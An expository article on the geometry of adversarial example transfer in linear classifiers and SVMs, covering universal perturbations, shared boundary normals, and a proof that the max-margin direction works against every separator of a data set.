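# Why adversarial perturbations transfer across inputs and classifiers: the geometry of linear separators and max-margin SVMs

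## What does it mean for an adversarial perturbation to transfer?

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label. An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, when the classifier labeled the original correctly. The two versions usually look the same to a person. The difference between them is the adversarial perturbation.

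A perturbation transfers if it still works on inputs or classifiers other than those the attacker used to compute it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes transfer between networks with different architectures, between different learning techniques, and even between models for different tasks, such as object detection and scene segmentation. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can use it to attack a system without access to its internals. It is also surprising, since it suggests that separately trained classifiers share weaknesses.

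Transfer is hard to study in deep networks because the boundary between their labels can have almost any shape. Linear classifiers are far simpler, and *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that some transfer must occur between them. The proof uses only a few ideas from elementary geometry.

### Linear classifiers and margins

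An input with d features is a point x in d-dimensional space. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a number b, and it computes the score w·x + b, where the dot product w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It outputs the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. For any two points p and q on the boundary, w·(p − q) = 0, so w is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary.

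Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no label, so we can scale w to length 1. The absolute value of the score is then the distance to the boundary. From a point with score t > 0, moving a distance t along −w lowers the score by t(w·w) = t, so the move ends on the boundary. No shorter move reaches it, because a displacement of length d changes the dot product with a unit vector by at most d.

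In a toy data set, the points (0, 1) and (1, 3) have label +1, and the points (0, −1) and (−1, −3) have label −1. Classifier A, with normal (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0, gives these four points scores of 0.6, 2.6, −0.6 and −2.6. It labels all of them correctly, so it is a separator of the data set. A data set is linearly separable if it has at least one separator. The margin of a separator is its distance to the nearest training point, which is 0.6 for A.

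Separable data normally have infinitely many separators. Classifier B, with normal (−0.8, 0.6) and b = 0, also classifies all four points correctly, with scores 0.6, 1, −0.6 and −1. So does the classifier with normal (0, 1) and b = 0, whose margin is 1. This is the largest possible margin on these data because the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are 2 apart and every separator's boundary must cross the segment between them, so the boundary is at most 1 away from at least one of the points.

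The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the rule that always picks the separator with the largest margin. Writing y_i for the label of training point x_i, it solves

maximise, over all b and all w of length 1, the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i + b).

Multiplying by y_i makes the score of every correctly classified point positive. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, use an equivalent form in which the length of w can vary and the scale is set by requiring y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point. The nearest points then have a score of exactly 1 or −1 and lie at distance 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest w gives the largest margin. The problem is then to minimise ‖w‖² subject to these constraints, and it has a unique solution. The nearest points are called support vectors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in their textbook *Understanding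 Machine Learning* that the optimal w is a weighted sum of the support vectors alone. In the toy data, the support vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and deleting the other two points would not change the result.

Real data are often not separable, and then the hard-margin problem has no solution at all. One might ask instead for the hyperplane with the fewest training errors, but that problem is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Cortes and Vapnik got around this by charging for the size of each violation instead of counting errors. Every training point gets a slack s_i ≥ 0, and the soft-margin SVM in its now usual form solves

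minimise ½‖w‖² + C·(s_1 + … + s_n) subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − s_i.

A point with zero slack meets the original constraint. A point with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and one with slack above 1 is misclassified. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large C allows few violations, and on separable data a large enough C gives the hard-margin solution. A small C gives a wider margin but allows some errors. More loosely, a soft-margin classifier is any linear classifier that may make such errors on its training data, whether or not it is an SVM.

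### Directions and perturbations

Charles and colleagues call a vector v an adversarial direction for a classifier h at a point x with true label y if h labels x correctly but gives x + cv a label other than y for some c > 0. The displacement cv is then an adversarial perturbation. The definition sets no upper limit on c.

That omission makes the notion very permissive. Take a linear classifier and a point with label +1. Moving a distance c along a unit vector v changes the score by c(w·v), so whenever w·v is negative, however slightly, the score must eventually drop below zero. Half of all directions meet that condition. What separates them is the price. The move has to be longer than the score divided by |w·v|, and this is cheapest for v = −w, where it equals the distance to the boundary. A direction 89 degrees away from −w is still adversarial by the definition, but it needs a move about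 57 times as long. (For a point with label −1 all the signs reverse, and the cheapest direction is +w.)

If a perturbation is too large, people no longer recognize the picture as a stop sign, which defeats the purpose of the attack. In practice, researchers therefore limit the perturbation's size in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, capped the Euclidean length at 2,000 for photographs whose average length was about 50,000. In a second set of runs, they allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10, where the largest value in an image averaged about 250. Both limits are roughly 4% of the corresponding image average.

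The claim that the same direction is adversarial for both classifiers is much weaker than the claim that the same small perturbation fools both. Even if the first claim is proven, the perturbation needed to fool both classifiers along that direction may be too large to count as an attack.

### Across inputs and across classifiers

The word "transfer" covers two phenomena, either of which can occur without the other. In transfer across inputs, a direction or perturbation found at one input also works at many others on the same classifier. A single fixed displacement that changes the label of many inputs is a universal perturbation. In transfer across classifiers, a direction or perturbation computed on one classifier, the surrogate, also works against a separately trained one, the target, though the input may stay the same. Transfer across classifiers could occur without transfer across inputs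 if an attacker computed a new perturbation for every photograph and each one fooled a second network on its own photograph but had no effect on any other. Conversely, a universal perturbation for one network might have no effect on another.

Transfer across classifiers was discovered first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that images altered to fool one network also raised the error rate of a network trained on different examples. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. For each test image, they computed a minimal perturbation that fooled a network from the first half, then tested the perturbed images on a network of the same design from the second half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about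 the same size, so the minimal perturbations transferred only weakly. When they stretched the perturbations from an average change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the error rose to 43%, while noise of the stretched size produced only 2.7%, which shows that the increase depended on the perturbations' direction as well as their length.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, and proposed that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. They argued that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, for which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. They made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier (a linear classifier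 for more than two labels) and a radial basis function network, which responds to closeness to a stored point and is much less linear. Among the images that both the deep network and the other model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. This fits the proposal, though Goodfellow and colleagues say the proposal does not explain every shared mistake. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against the assumption that a network is close to linear around each input, finding that the path from an input to an adversarial example crosses more of the network's linear pieces than a path in a random direction.

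Transfer soon became a method of attack. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker who sees only a remote classifier's output labels can train a substitute on those labels, craft adversarial examples against the substitute, and use them to fool the original. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples made this way. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples made with logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to other kinds of targets, including SVMs, and found that both deep networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every technique it studied except decision trees. These rates are high, but they are weaker evidence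 than the split-MNIST result that classifiers are naturally similar, because some of the similarity comes from training the substitute to copy the target.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated transfer across inputs on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found that a single barely visible perturbation could change a network's label on most photographs. To compute it, they went through a sample of training images. Wherever the current perturbation failed, they added the smallest further change that moved that image across the decision boundary, then shrank the total if it exceeded a size limit. When they limited how much each pixel could change, the perturbation computed for each of six networks changed that network's label on 78% to 94% of validation images, none of which had been used to compute it. The perturbations also transferred across classifiers,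 but less well. A perturbation computed on one network changed another's labels on 39% to 74% of images, depending on the pair.

### Why transfer is puzzling

The definitions do not guarantee that a perturbation transfers. In the toy example, classifiers A and B both give the point (0, 1) a score of 0.6. Suppose an attacker who knows only A perturbs this point. The shortest way to flip A's label is to move against A's normal, in the direction (−0.8, −0.6). A step of length 0.7 takes the point to (−0.56, 0.58), where A's score is −0.1 and its label flips, but B's score rises to about 0.8. Because the two normals have dot product −0.28, every unit of movement in this direction adds 0.28 to B's score. The best direction against A therefore fails against B at any length, and by symmetry the best direction against B fails against A.

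A and B both classify all of their shared training data correctly. Charles and colleagues draw a similar pair to show that not all adversarial directions transfer, even between linear separators of one data set. Some do transfer. For example, moving the point (0, 1) straight down flips both labels once the step is longer than 1. The vector (0, 1) is also the normal of the max-margin separator, and Charles and colleagues prove that using this normal works against every separator of the data. But the attacker in the example had no reason to choose this direction. An attack on A uses only A's weights, and there is no obvious reason why a displacement that crosses one boundary should cross another.

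## Why does one direction work on many inputs of the same classifier?

Transfer across inputs is easier to explain than transfer across classifiers because it involves only one classifier. If that classifier is linear and has two labels, one line of algebra is enough to explain it. A classifier with more labels has many boundaries, so the explanation depends on how similar their normals are.

### One hyperplane

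Take a linear classifier with unit normal w, and an input x that it correctly labels y. Its signed distance to the boundary, y(w·x + b), is positive. Moving x a distance c in the direction −yw changes it to

y(w·(x − cyw) + b) = y(w·x + b) − c.

The drop is c for every x, so −yw is an adversarial direction for every correctly classified input with label y. Only the distance needed to cross the decision boundary varies between these inputs. Moving along another unit vector v instead multiplies this distance by 1/|w·v| for every input.

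An attacker who moves every input of one class a distance c straight toward the boundary therefore fools exactly those that lie closer to it than c. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove a lower bound on the fraction of inputs fooled by this kind of attack for a wide range of classifiers, and show that the bound is exact for a linear one.

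The perturbation −yw points in opposite directions for the two classes because it depends on the label y. In the toy data of the previous section, the separator with normal (0, 1) gives the four points scores of 1, 3, −1 and −3. Adding the vector (0, −4) to all of them changes the scores to −3, −1, −5 and −7. Both positive points cross the boundary, but both negative points move further from it, and a longer vector would do the same. A single fixed vector can therefore fool only one side of a binary classifier, which is at most half of a balanced data set. "Universal" here means universal for one class, and Dohmatob and colleagues' definition counts only the inputs on one side of the boundary. An attacker who can see the current label can easily get around this limit by adding the vector to inputs of one class and subtracting it from inputs of the other.

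### Why the step can be small

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the shared perturbation will often be small because images have so many pixels, though sharing a direction doesn't guarantee this. They limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's Euclidean length, so the best attack changes every pixel by the maximum amount, with the same sign as that pixel's weight.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as the MNIST digits do, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can raise or lower each pixel by 0.1. (The weight vector does not have length 1 in this example.) If the sign of each pixel's change matches the sign of its weight, each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, for a total of 7.84. If the attacker picks the signs by coin flip, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Both perturbations have length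 2.8, but the aligned one changes the score by 28 times as much as a typical random one. For n pixels, the aligned change grows in proportion to n and the typical random change in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned attack on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack on a linear classifier depends only on the signs of the weights and the label, so it added the same vector to every 3 and subtracted that vector from every 7.

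Random noise is weak for the same reason that randomly chosen signs are. Let v be a random unit vector in d dimensions, and let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The squares of v's coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d, and by symmetry (w·v)² also averages 1/d. A typical |w·v| is therefore about 1/√d, so reaching the boundary along a random direction typically takes a move about √d times the shortest distance to it. That is 28 times for an MNIST digit and nearly 400 times for a color photograph of 150,000 numbers.

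*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this estimate and extends it to an attacker who draws a random subspace of dimension m and uses the best vector inside it. The required length is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times the minimum length. The approximation is good once m is in the hundreds, but for a single random direction it gives only the order of magnitude, since that direction can be almost parallel to the boundary. The paper also proves similar bounds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

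Training on random noise is also a poor defense, because the noise hardly ever moves an input far in the direction that changes the classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout neural network on digits with random changes of plus or minus 0.25 in each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of digits with adversarial changes of the same size, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

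Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high dimension does not make linear classifiers vulnerable. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the original score and the change a perturbation can cause both grow in proportion to the number of pixels. The perturbation needed to cancel the score therefore stays the same size relative to the image. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. These perturbations were plainly visible.

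This objection seems right that dimension alone does not make the required step small. The step's size depends on how far apart the classes lie along w. The comparison with noise still holds, because it does not depend on the original score. By the √d rule, random noise must be about 28 times as long as the aligned perturbation on the small digits and about 200 times as long on the large ones. The extra pixels did not reduce the change per pixel needed to fool the SVM, but they made random noise less effective relative to the aligned perturbation.

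### Many boundaries at once

A linear classifier with L labels has a weight vector w_k and a number b_k for each label k. It computes a score w_k·x + b_k for each label and picks the highest. Labels i and j tie where (w_i − w_j)·x + b_i − b_j = 0, so the boundary between them has normal w_i − w_j. Ten digits make 45 pairs and up to 45 different normals. Yet all of these normals are combinations of just nine vectors, because

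w_i − w_j = (w_i − w_L) − (w_j − w_L).

With L labels, the normals to the decision boundaries span at most L − 1 dimensions. For digits, that is 9 out of 784, and moving an input any distance perpendicular to all nine doesn't change its predicted label. Zou, Su and colleagues make a similar observation in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* about the last layer of image networks, which is itself a linear classifier. When that layer has 4,096 input features and 1,000 labels, its output stays constant along at least 3,096 dimensions.

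One fixed vector can also fool a linear classifier on a larger share of inputs when there are more labels. Adding cv to any input changes the score of label k by c(w_k·v). As c grows, the label with the largest w_k·v eventually gets the highest score on every input. (If two labels tie for the largest w_k·v, the starting scores decide between them.) A long enough perturbation therefore changes the classifier's output on every input except those that already had that label. With balanced classes, the fooling rate is at most 50% for two labels, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

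Deep networks show something similar. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a universal perturbation to the ImageNet validation photographs, the new labels GoogLeNet assigned were mostly a few "dominant" ones, although their algorithm did not target those labels. They drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to the same label.

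### The flat-boundary theorem

The cap says nothing about how long the shared vector has to be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*, bound its length for classifiers whose boundaries are flat near the data. For each input x, let r(x) be the shortest displacement that reaches the boundary. It is perpendicular to the boundary where it arrives. Choose units so that r(x) has length 1 for every input. The theorem has two assumptions:

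- **Flatness.** Near each input, the boundary acts as a hyperplane: any displacement v of length up to ρ with r(x)·v ≥ 1 changes the label.
- **Shared normals.** There is a subspace S of dimension k that nearly contains the normals. For almost every input, the projection of r(x) onto S has length at least 1 − ξ, for some ξ below 1.

Then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a vector v of length

ρ = √(ek) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718,

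such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs, adding v or subtracting it changes the label.

The proof picks v at random. Draw it uniformly from the vectors of length ρ in S, and fix one input x. The part of r(x) that sticks out of S is perpendicular to v, so it adds nothing to r(x)·v. The part inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. Let q be the cosine of the angle between that part and v. Then

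|r(x)·v| ≥ ρ(1 − ξ)|q|,

and with ρ as above the right-hand side reaches 1 as soon as |q| is at least δ/√(ek). Now q has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector in k dimensions. Its typical size is about 1/√k, and the probability that it falls below δ/√(ek) in size is at most δ. So for this input, v or −v succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The same holds for almost every input, so the share of inputs on which v or −v succeeds, averaged over all draws of v, is at least 1 − δ. Some particular v must do at least as well as this average. Good vectors are also not rare, because an average failure share of at most δ means that at least half of the draws fail on no more than 2δ of the inputs.

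For a perturbation drawn from S, the bound is proportional to √k and does not depend on the dimension d of the whole input space. Drawing from the whole space would make it proportional to √d. The theorem applies directly to a linear classifier with L labels, since its boundaries are flat and its normals lie in L − 1 dimensions. So ξ = 0, k = L − 1 and ρ = √(e(L − 1))/δ. (If the inputs lie at different distances from the boundary, all at most D, multiplying ρ by D is enough.) For ten digits and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 49 times the distance to the boundary. Drawing from all 784 dimensions raises it to about 462 times.

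A factor of 49 is still large, but much of it comes from looseness in the proof. With two labels there is only one normal, so a vector of length 1 along it reaches the boundary from one side or the other, whereas the formula with k = 1 and δ = 0.1 gives a length of 16. I therefore trust the growth with √k more than the constant. A random draw also doesn't depend on which way the normals point within S, so an attacker who chooses the direction based on them can do better.

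The theorem allows either adding v or subtracting it, so the problem of the label returns. The direction is universal, but the sign may differ from input to input. If the attacker must use the same sign for every input, the better of v and −v is guaranteed to fool only a share (1 − δ)/2 of the inputs, half the share guaranteed when the sign can vary.

### How much do the normals of a real network share?

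Before the theorem existed, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the normals to the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. For many validation photographs, they computed the shortest perturbation that changed the label, scaled it to length 1, and stacked the results as the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the columns lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A binary linear classifier would have one nonzero singular value, because all its normals are parallel. The singular values of random unit vectors would decline slowly, but CaffeNet's declined quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of its normals.

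They then tested whether those directions were enough to fool the network. All the perturbations had a Euclidean length of 2,000, the size limit from their original attack:

| Perturbation of CaffeNet | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole input space | 10% |
| Random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors | 38% |
| Universal perturbation from their algorithm | 85% |

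The 38% comes from photographs not used to compute the singular vectors, so the shared directions are a property of the network's boundary and not just of one sample of images. By the √d rule, random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most photographs, and the shortest perturbation tailored to a single photograph would have a length of roughly 50. The universal perturbation was therefore about 40 times as long as a tailored one and a tenth as long as the noise.

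A small shared subspace would also explain why the algorithm needs so few examples. With only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, it found a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the validation images. The subspace still has room for very different perturbations. Running the algorithm on the same images in a different order gave perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.1. This variety makes it hard to train a network to resist them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training the VGG-F network on images with universal perturbations added, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round of this training it was 80.0%.

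The theorem needs a subspace that nearly contains the normals at almost every input, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. Dohmatob and colleagues require only that, for most inputs, the gradient of the score (the direction in which it rises fastest) has a projection of at least some fixed length onto the subspace. If the gradients are also large enough and change slowly enough, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs that lie close to the boundary, minus an allowance for inputs whose gradients are too small or project too little onto the subspace. Their bound has no factor of √k, but it lets the attacker use a different vector in the subspace for each input, so it describes a universal perturbation only when the subspace is a line.

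For that case they computed gradient directions at 1,000 inputs and took the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, the direction in which the gradient directions vary most. On separate test inputs, the fooling rate rose rapidly with the length of the step along this eigenvector, both for small networks on simulated data and for a network trained to tell 0s from 8s. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a close variant outside of images, to attack neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals.

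### Curved boundaries

The gap between 38% and 85% has two possible explanations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first attributed it to the choice of direction, since their algorithm searches for a good vector instead of drawing one at random. In *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*, they add that the flat model leaves out the curvature of the boundary, which matters a great deal for deep networks.

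A displacement perpendicular to r(x) never reaches a flat boundary, but it eventually reaches one that curves towards the input. If the input is at distance 1 and the curvature is at least κ, where κ is small, the displacement reaches the boundary after a length of about 1/√κ. Both v and −v reach it, so the attacker no longer has to choose a sign. The curved-boundary theorem therefore guarantees a true universal perturbation, provided that there is a subspace in which the boundary curves this way along most directions for almost every input. The perturbation's length is at most 1/√κ plus a term that shrinks as the dimension of the subspace grows.

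To find such a subspace, they averaged the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images for LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs. Random vectors from the most curved directions changed the label on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise must be to have the same effect. These vectors worked about as well as those from their earlier algorithm, which required at least 2,000 images, and better than random vectors from the subspace of normals. The universal perturbations from the earlier algorithm also lay along strongly curved directions, although that algorithm does not measure curvature.

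Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues object that the theorem defines curvature at the boundary point closest to each input, which makes the assumption hard to check in practice. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports inaccuracies in earlier curvature estimates and proposes a method to correct them. The 85% fooling rate does not depend on those estimates, since it comes from counting changed labels.

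Dohmatob and colleagues also work out an extreme case, in which the region for one label is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the inputs fill it evenly. If the ball is shifted by ε in any direction, it overlaps the original in at most e^(−dε²/8) of its volume. In 784 dimensions, a shift of 0.2 therefore moves at least 98% of the inputs out of the region, and the attacker needs to know only the size of the ball. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so this figure is not an estimate for a real network. The example does show that curvature can make every direction equally effective, whereas a random direction is among the worst choices against a hyperplane.

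A linear classifier's decision boundaries have zero curvature, so whether one direction works on many inputs depends only on the boundaries' normals. Within one classifier, these normals are closely related: with two labels there is a single normal, and with L labels the normals lie in a space of at most L − 1 dimensions. Separately trained classifiers need not have similar normals, as A and B showed in the toy data.

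## Why does the max-margin direction work against every separator of the same data?

Moving the positive toy points straight down makes both A and B misclassify them, even though the best direction against either classifier fails against the other. Whether a group of linear classifiers shares such a direction depends only on their normal vectors, regardless of what data produced them.

### When linear classifiers share a direction

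Suppose k linear classifiers with unit normals w_1, …, w_k all correctly label an input +1. If u is a unit vector, moving the input along −u lowers classifier i's score by w_i·u per unit of distance. So −u is an adversarial direction for all of them exactly when w_i·u > 0 for every i. (For label −1, the direction is +u.) The offsets b_i affect how far the input must move before its label flips, but not whether it eventually flips. Since w_i·u is the cosine of the angle between w_i and u, the classifiers share an adversarial direction exactly when some u is less than 90 degrees from every normal.

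With two classifiers, the obvious candidate is the bisector of the angle θ between their normals, which points along w_1 + w_2. The dot product of w_1 + w_2 with either normal is 1 + cos θ, and its length is √(2 + 2cos θ). The cosine between the bisector and either normal is therefore

(1 + cos θ)/√(2 + 2cos θ) = √((1 + cos θ)/2) = cos(θ/2).

If the normals of two linear classifiers are at an angle θ, their bisector has a cosine of cos(θ/2) with each normal. This is positive for every θ below 180 degrees, so the classifiers share an adversarial direction unless their normals are exactly opposite. For A and B, cos θ is −0.28 and the bisector is (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.6 with each normal.

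Three linear classifiers may have no perturbation direction that works against all of them, even if every pair has one. Suppose their unit normals w_i lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The bisector of any two normals has a cosine of 0.5 with both, but the three normals add up to zero. For any direction u, the three dot products w_i·u therefore add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

Cancellation of this kind is the only obstacle. Gordan's theorem, a result from 1873 that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* lists among its special cases, says that for any finite list of vectors exactly one of these statements is true:

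- Some u has a positive dot product with every vector in the list.
- Some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the vectors zero.

Both can't hold at once, because the dot product of u with the weighted sum would have to be both positive and zero. The harder half is to show that a shared direction exists whenever the vectors don't cancel, and the proof also finds the best one. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1. The weighted sums then form the convex hull of the normals, and "no cancellation" means that this hull does not contain the origin. Let z be the shortest vector in the hull. For any normal w_i and any t between 0 and 1, the vector z + t(w_i − z) also lies in the hull, so it is at least as long as z. Its squared length is

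‖z‖² + 2t z·(w_i − z) + t²‖w_i − z‖².

A negative middle term would outweigh the last term for small enough t, so the middle term can't be negative. Therefore w_i·z ≥ ‖z‖², and the unit vector along z has a cosine of at least ‖z‖ with every normal.

No other direction has a better worst case. For any unit vector u, the smallest of the w_i·u is at most their weighted average. With the weights that produce z, this average is u·z, which is at most ‖z‖. In *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, Ramdas and Peña (2014) use the minimax theorem to prove the same equality between the best worst-case dot product and the distance from the origin to the hull. They also show that this distance is √(1 − r²), where r is the radius of the smallest ball containing a set of unit vectors. So classifiers share a direction exactly when their normals fit inside a ball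 of radius less than 1, and a smaller ball gives a better shared direction.

The shortest vector in a hull has the same role in multi-objective optimization, which aims to improve several objectives with a single step. The method in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) steps opposite to the shortest vector in the convex hull of the objectives' gradients. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves that this direction lowers every objective to first order unless the hull contains the origin.

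The normals of unrelated classifiers can be modeled as random directions, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. If k unit normals are exactly orthogonal, a weighted average with weights λ_i has squared length λ_1² + … + λ_k². This is smallest when every weight is 1/k, which gives a vector of length 1/√k. The best shared direction therefore has a cosine of 1/√k with each normal, or 0.1 for 100 classifiers. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to count separate attacks on one model. It shows that at most 1/α² mutually orthogonal directions can have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient, so at most 100 orthogonal attacks can have a cosine of 0.1 or more.

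In 784 dimensions, even 784 classifiers with mutually orthogonal normals share an adversarial direction, with a cosine of 1/28. This holds even if they were trained on completely different tasks, as long as they agree on the input's label. The existence of a shared direction is therefore weak evidence that classifiers are similar. A shared direction is harder to guarantee for all the separators of one data set, because there are infinitely many of them.

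### The proof for separators

If we average the normals and offsets of several separators of the same data, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, the averaged classifier's score at each training point is the same weighted average of the original scores. Those scores all have the correct sign, so the averaged classifier is also a separator. Its normal can't be zero, because its score would then be the same everywhere and couldn't be positive on one class and negative on the other. Since this holds for every choice of weights, Gordan's theorem implies that any finite collection of separators of the same data shares an adversarial direction.

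This argument still requires knowing the classifiers before choosing the direction. Charles and colleagues prove a stronger result, Theorem 4, in which one direction is determined by the data alone. Let S be a linearly separable data set with max-margin direction w*. Then −yw* is an adversarial direction for every separator of S at every training point with label y.

Their proof relies on two standard facts about the hard-margin SVM. There are weights α_i ≥ 0, one for each training point, such that

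w* = Σ α_i y_i x_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0.

The second equation means that the total weight on the positive points equals the total weight on the negative points.

Now let h be any separator of S, with normal w and offset b. Because h labels every training point correctly, y_i(w·x_i + b) > 0 for every i. Substituting the formula for w* gives

w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i).

Adding b inside each bracket and subtracting it again outside gives

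w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i + b) − b Σ α_i y_i.

The last sum is zero, so

w·w* = Σ α_i y_i (w·x_i + b).

No term on the right is negative, and at least one is positive, since w* would be zero if every α_i were zero. Hence w·w* > 0.

Moving x a distance c along −yw* therefore lowers its signed distance to h's boundary by c(w·w*), and h changes x's label once c is large enough. The direction works at every input that h labels correctly, including inputs outside the training set.

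The proof makes no assumption about how h was trained, so it covers logistic regression, a perceptron or a separator drawn by hand, as long as h labels S correctly. The balance condition Σ α_i y_i = 0 matters because it removes the offset b. Without it, a separator with a large offset could make the right-hand side negative.

The theorem also holds in reverse, because w·w* = w*·w. The best direction for attacking any separator h is −yw, and moving along it also lowers the correct label's signed score on the max-margin SVM. The SVM is therefore a perfect surrogate on this data set, since its normal works against every separator, but it is also vulnerable to every separator's normal.

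### The picture with two convex hulls

The same result is almost obvious from a drawing of the convex hulls of the positive and negative points. In two dimensions, each hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. When the data are separable, the hulls don't touch. Let p in the positive hull and q in the negative hull be the two points closest to each other, and let D be the distance between them.

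*Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) shows that maximizing the margin is equivalent to finding these two nearest points. *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* describes the resulting boundary as the hyperplane that bisects the shortest vector joining the hulls. To see why, suppose a separator has unit normal w and margin γ, so that every positive point scores at least γ. The score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so p also scores at least γ, and likewise q scores at most −γ. Subtracting gives w·(p − q) ≥ 2γ. Since w has length 1, w·(p − q) is at most D, so no margin can exceed D/2.

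The hyperplane halfway between p and q, perpendicular to the segment joining them, has exactly this margin. If a positive point lay closer to it than p does, moving slightly from p towards that point would bring us closer to q, and p would not be the nearest point. The same goes for the negative class. Hence

w* = (p − q)/D and γ* = D/2.

This also explains the two equations in the proof. The point p is a weighted average of positive training points and q is a weighted average of negative ones, with the weights in each class summing to 1. Dividing all these weights by D gives the α_i, which therefore sum to 1/D in each class.

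Theorem 4 follows because any separator must put the whole positive hull on its positive side and the whole negative hull on its negative side. It therefore scores p above zero and q below zero, so its score falls from p to q. A linear score changes at the same rate along parallel lines, so moving any input in the direction from p to q also lowers its score, and moving it far enough makes the score negative.

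The direction from any point of the positive hull to any point of the negative hull lowers the score of every separator, so this step does not require p and q to be the nearest points. The nearest pair gives the best guarantee on the length of the perturbation.

### All the shared directions

The simplest direction that works against every separator runs from one positive training point x_i to one negative training point x_j. An attacker can find it with one training example of each class and no classifier. Moving x_i the full distance turns it into x_j, which every separator labels −1 by definition. Because the separators are linear, the same direction also works at every other positive input, though it may need a longer move.

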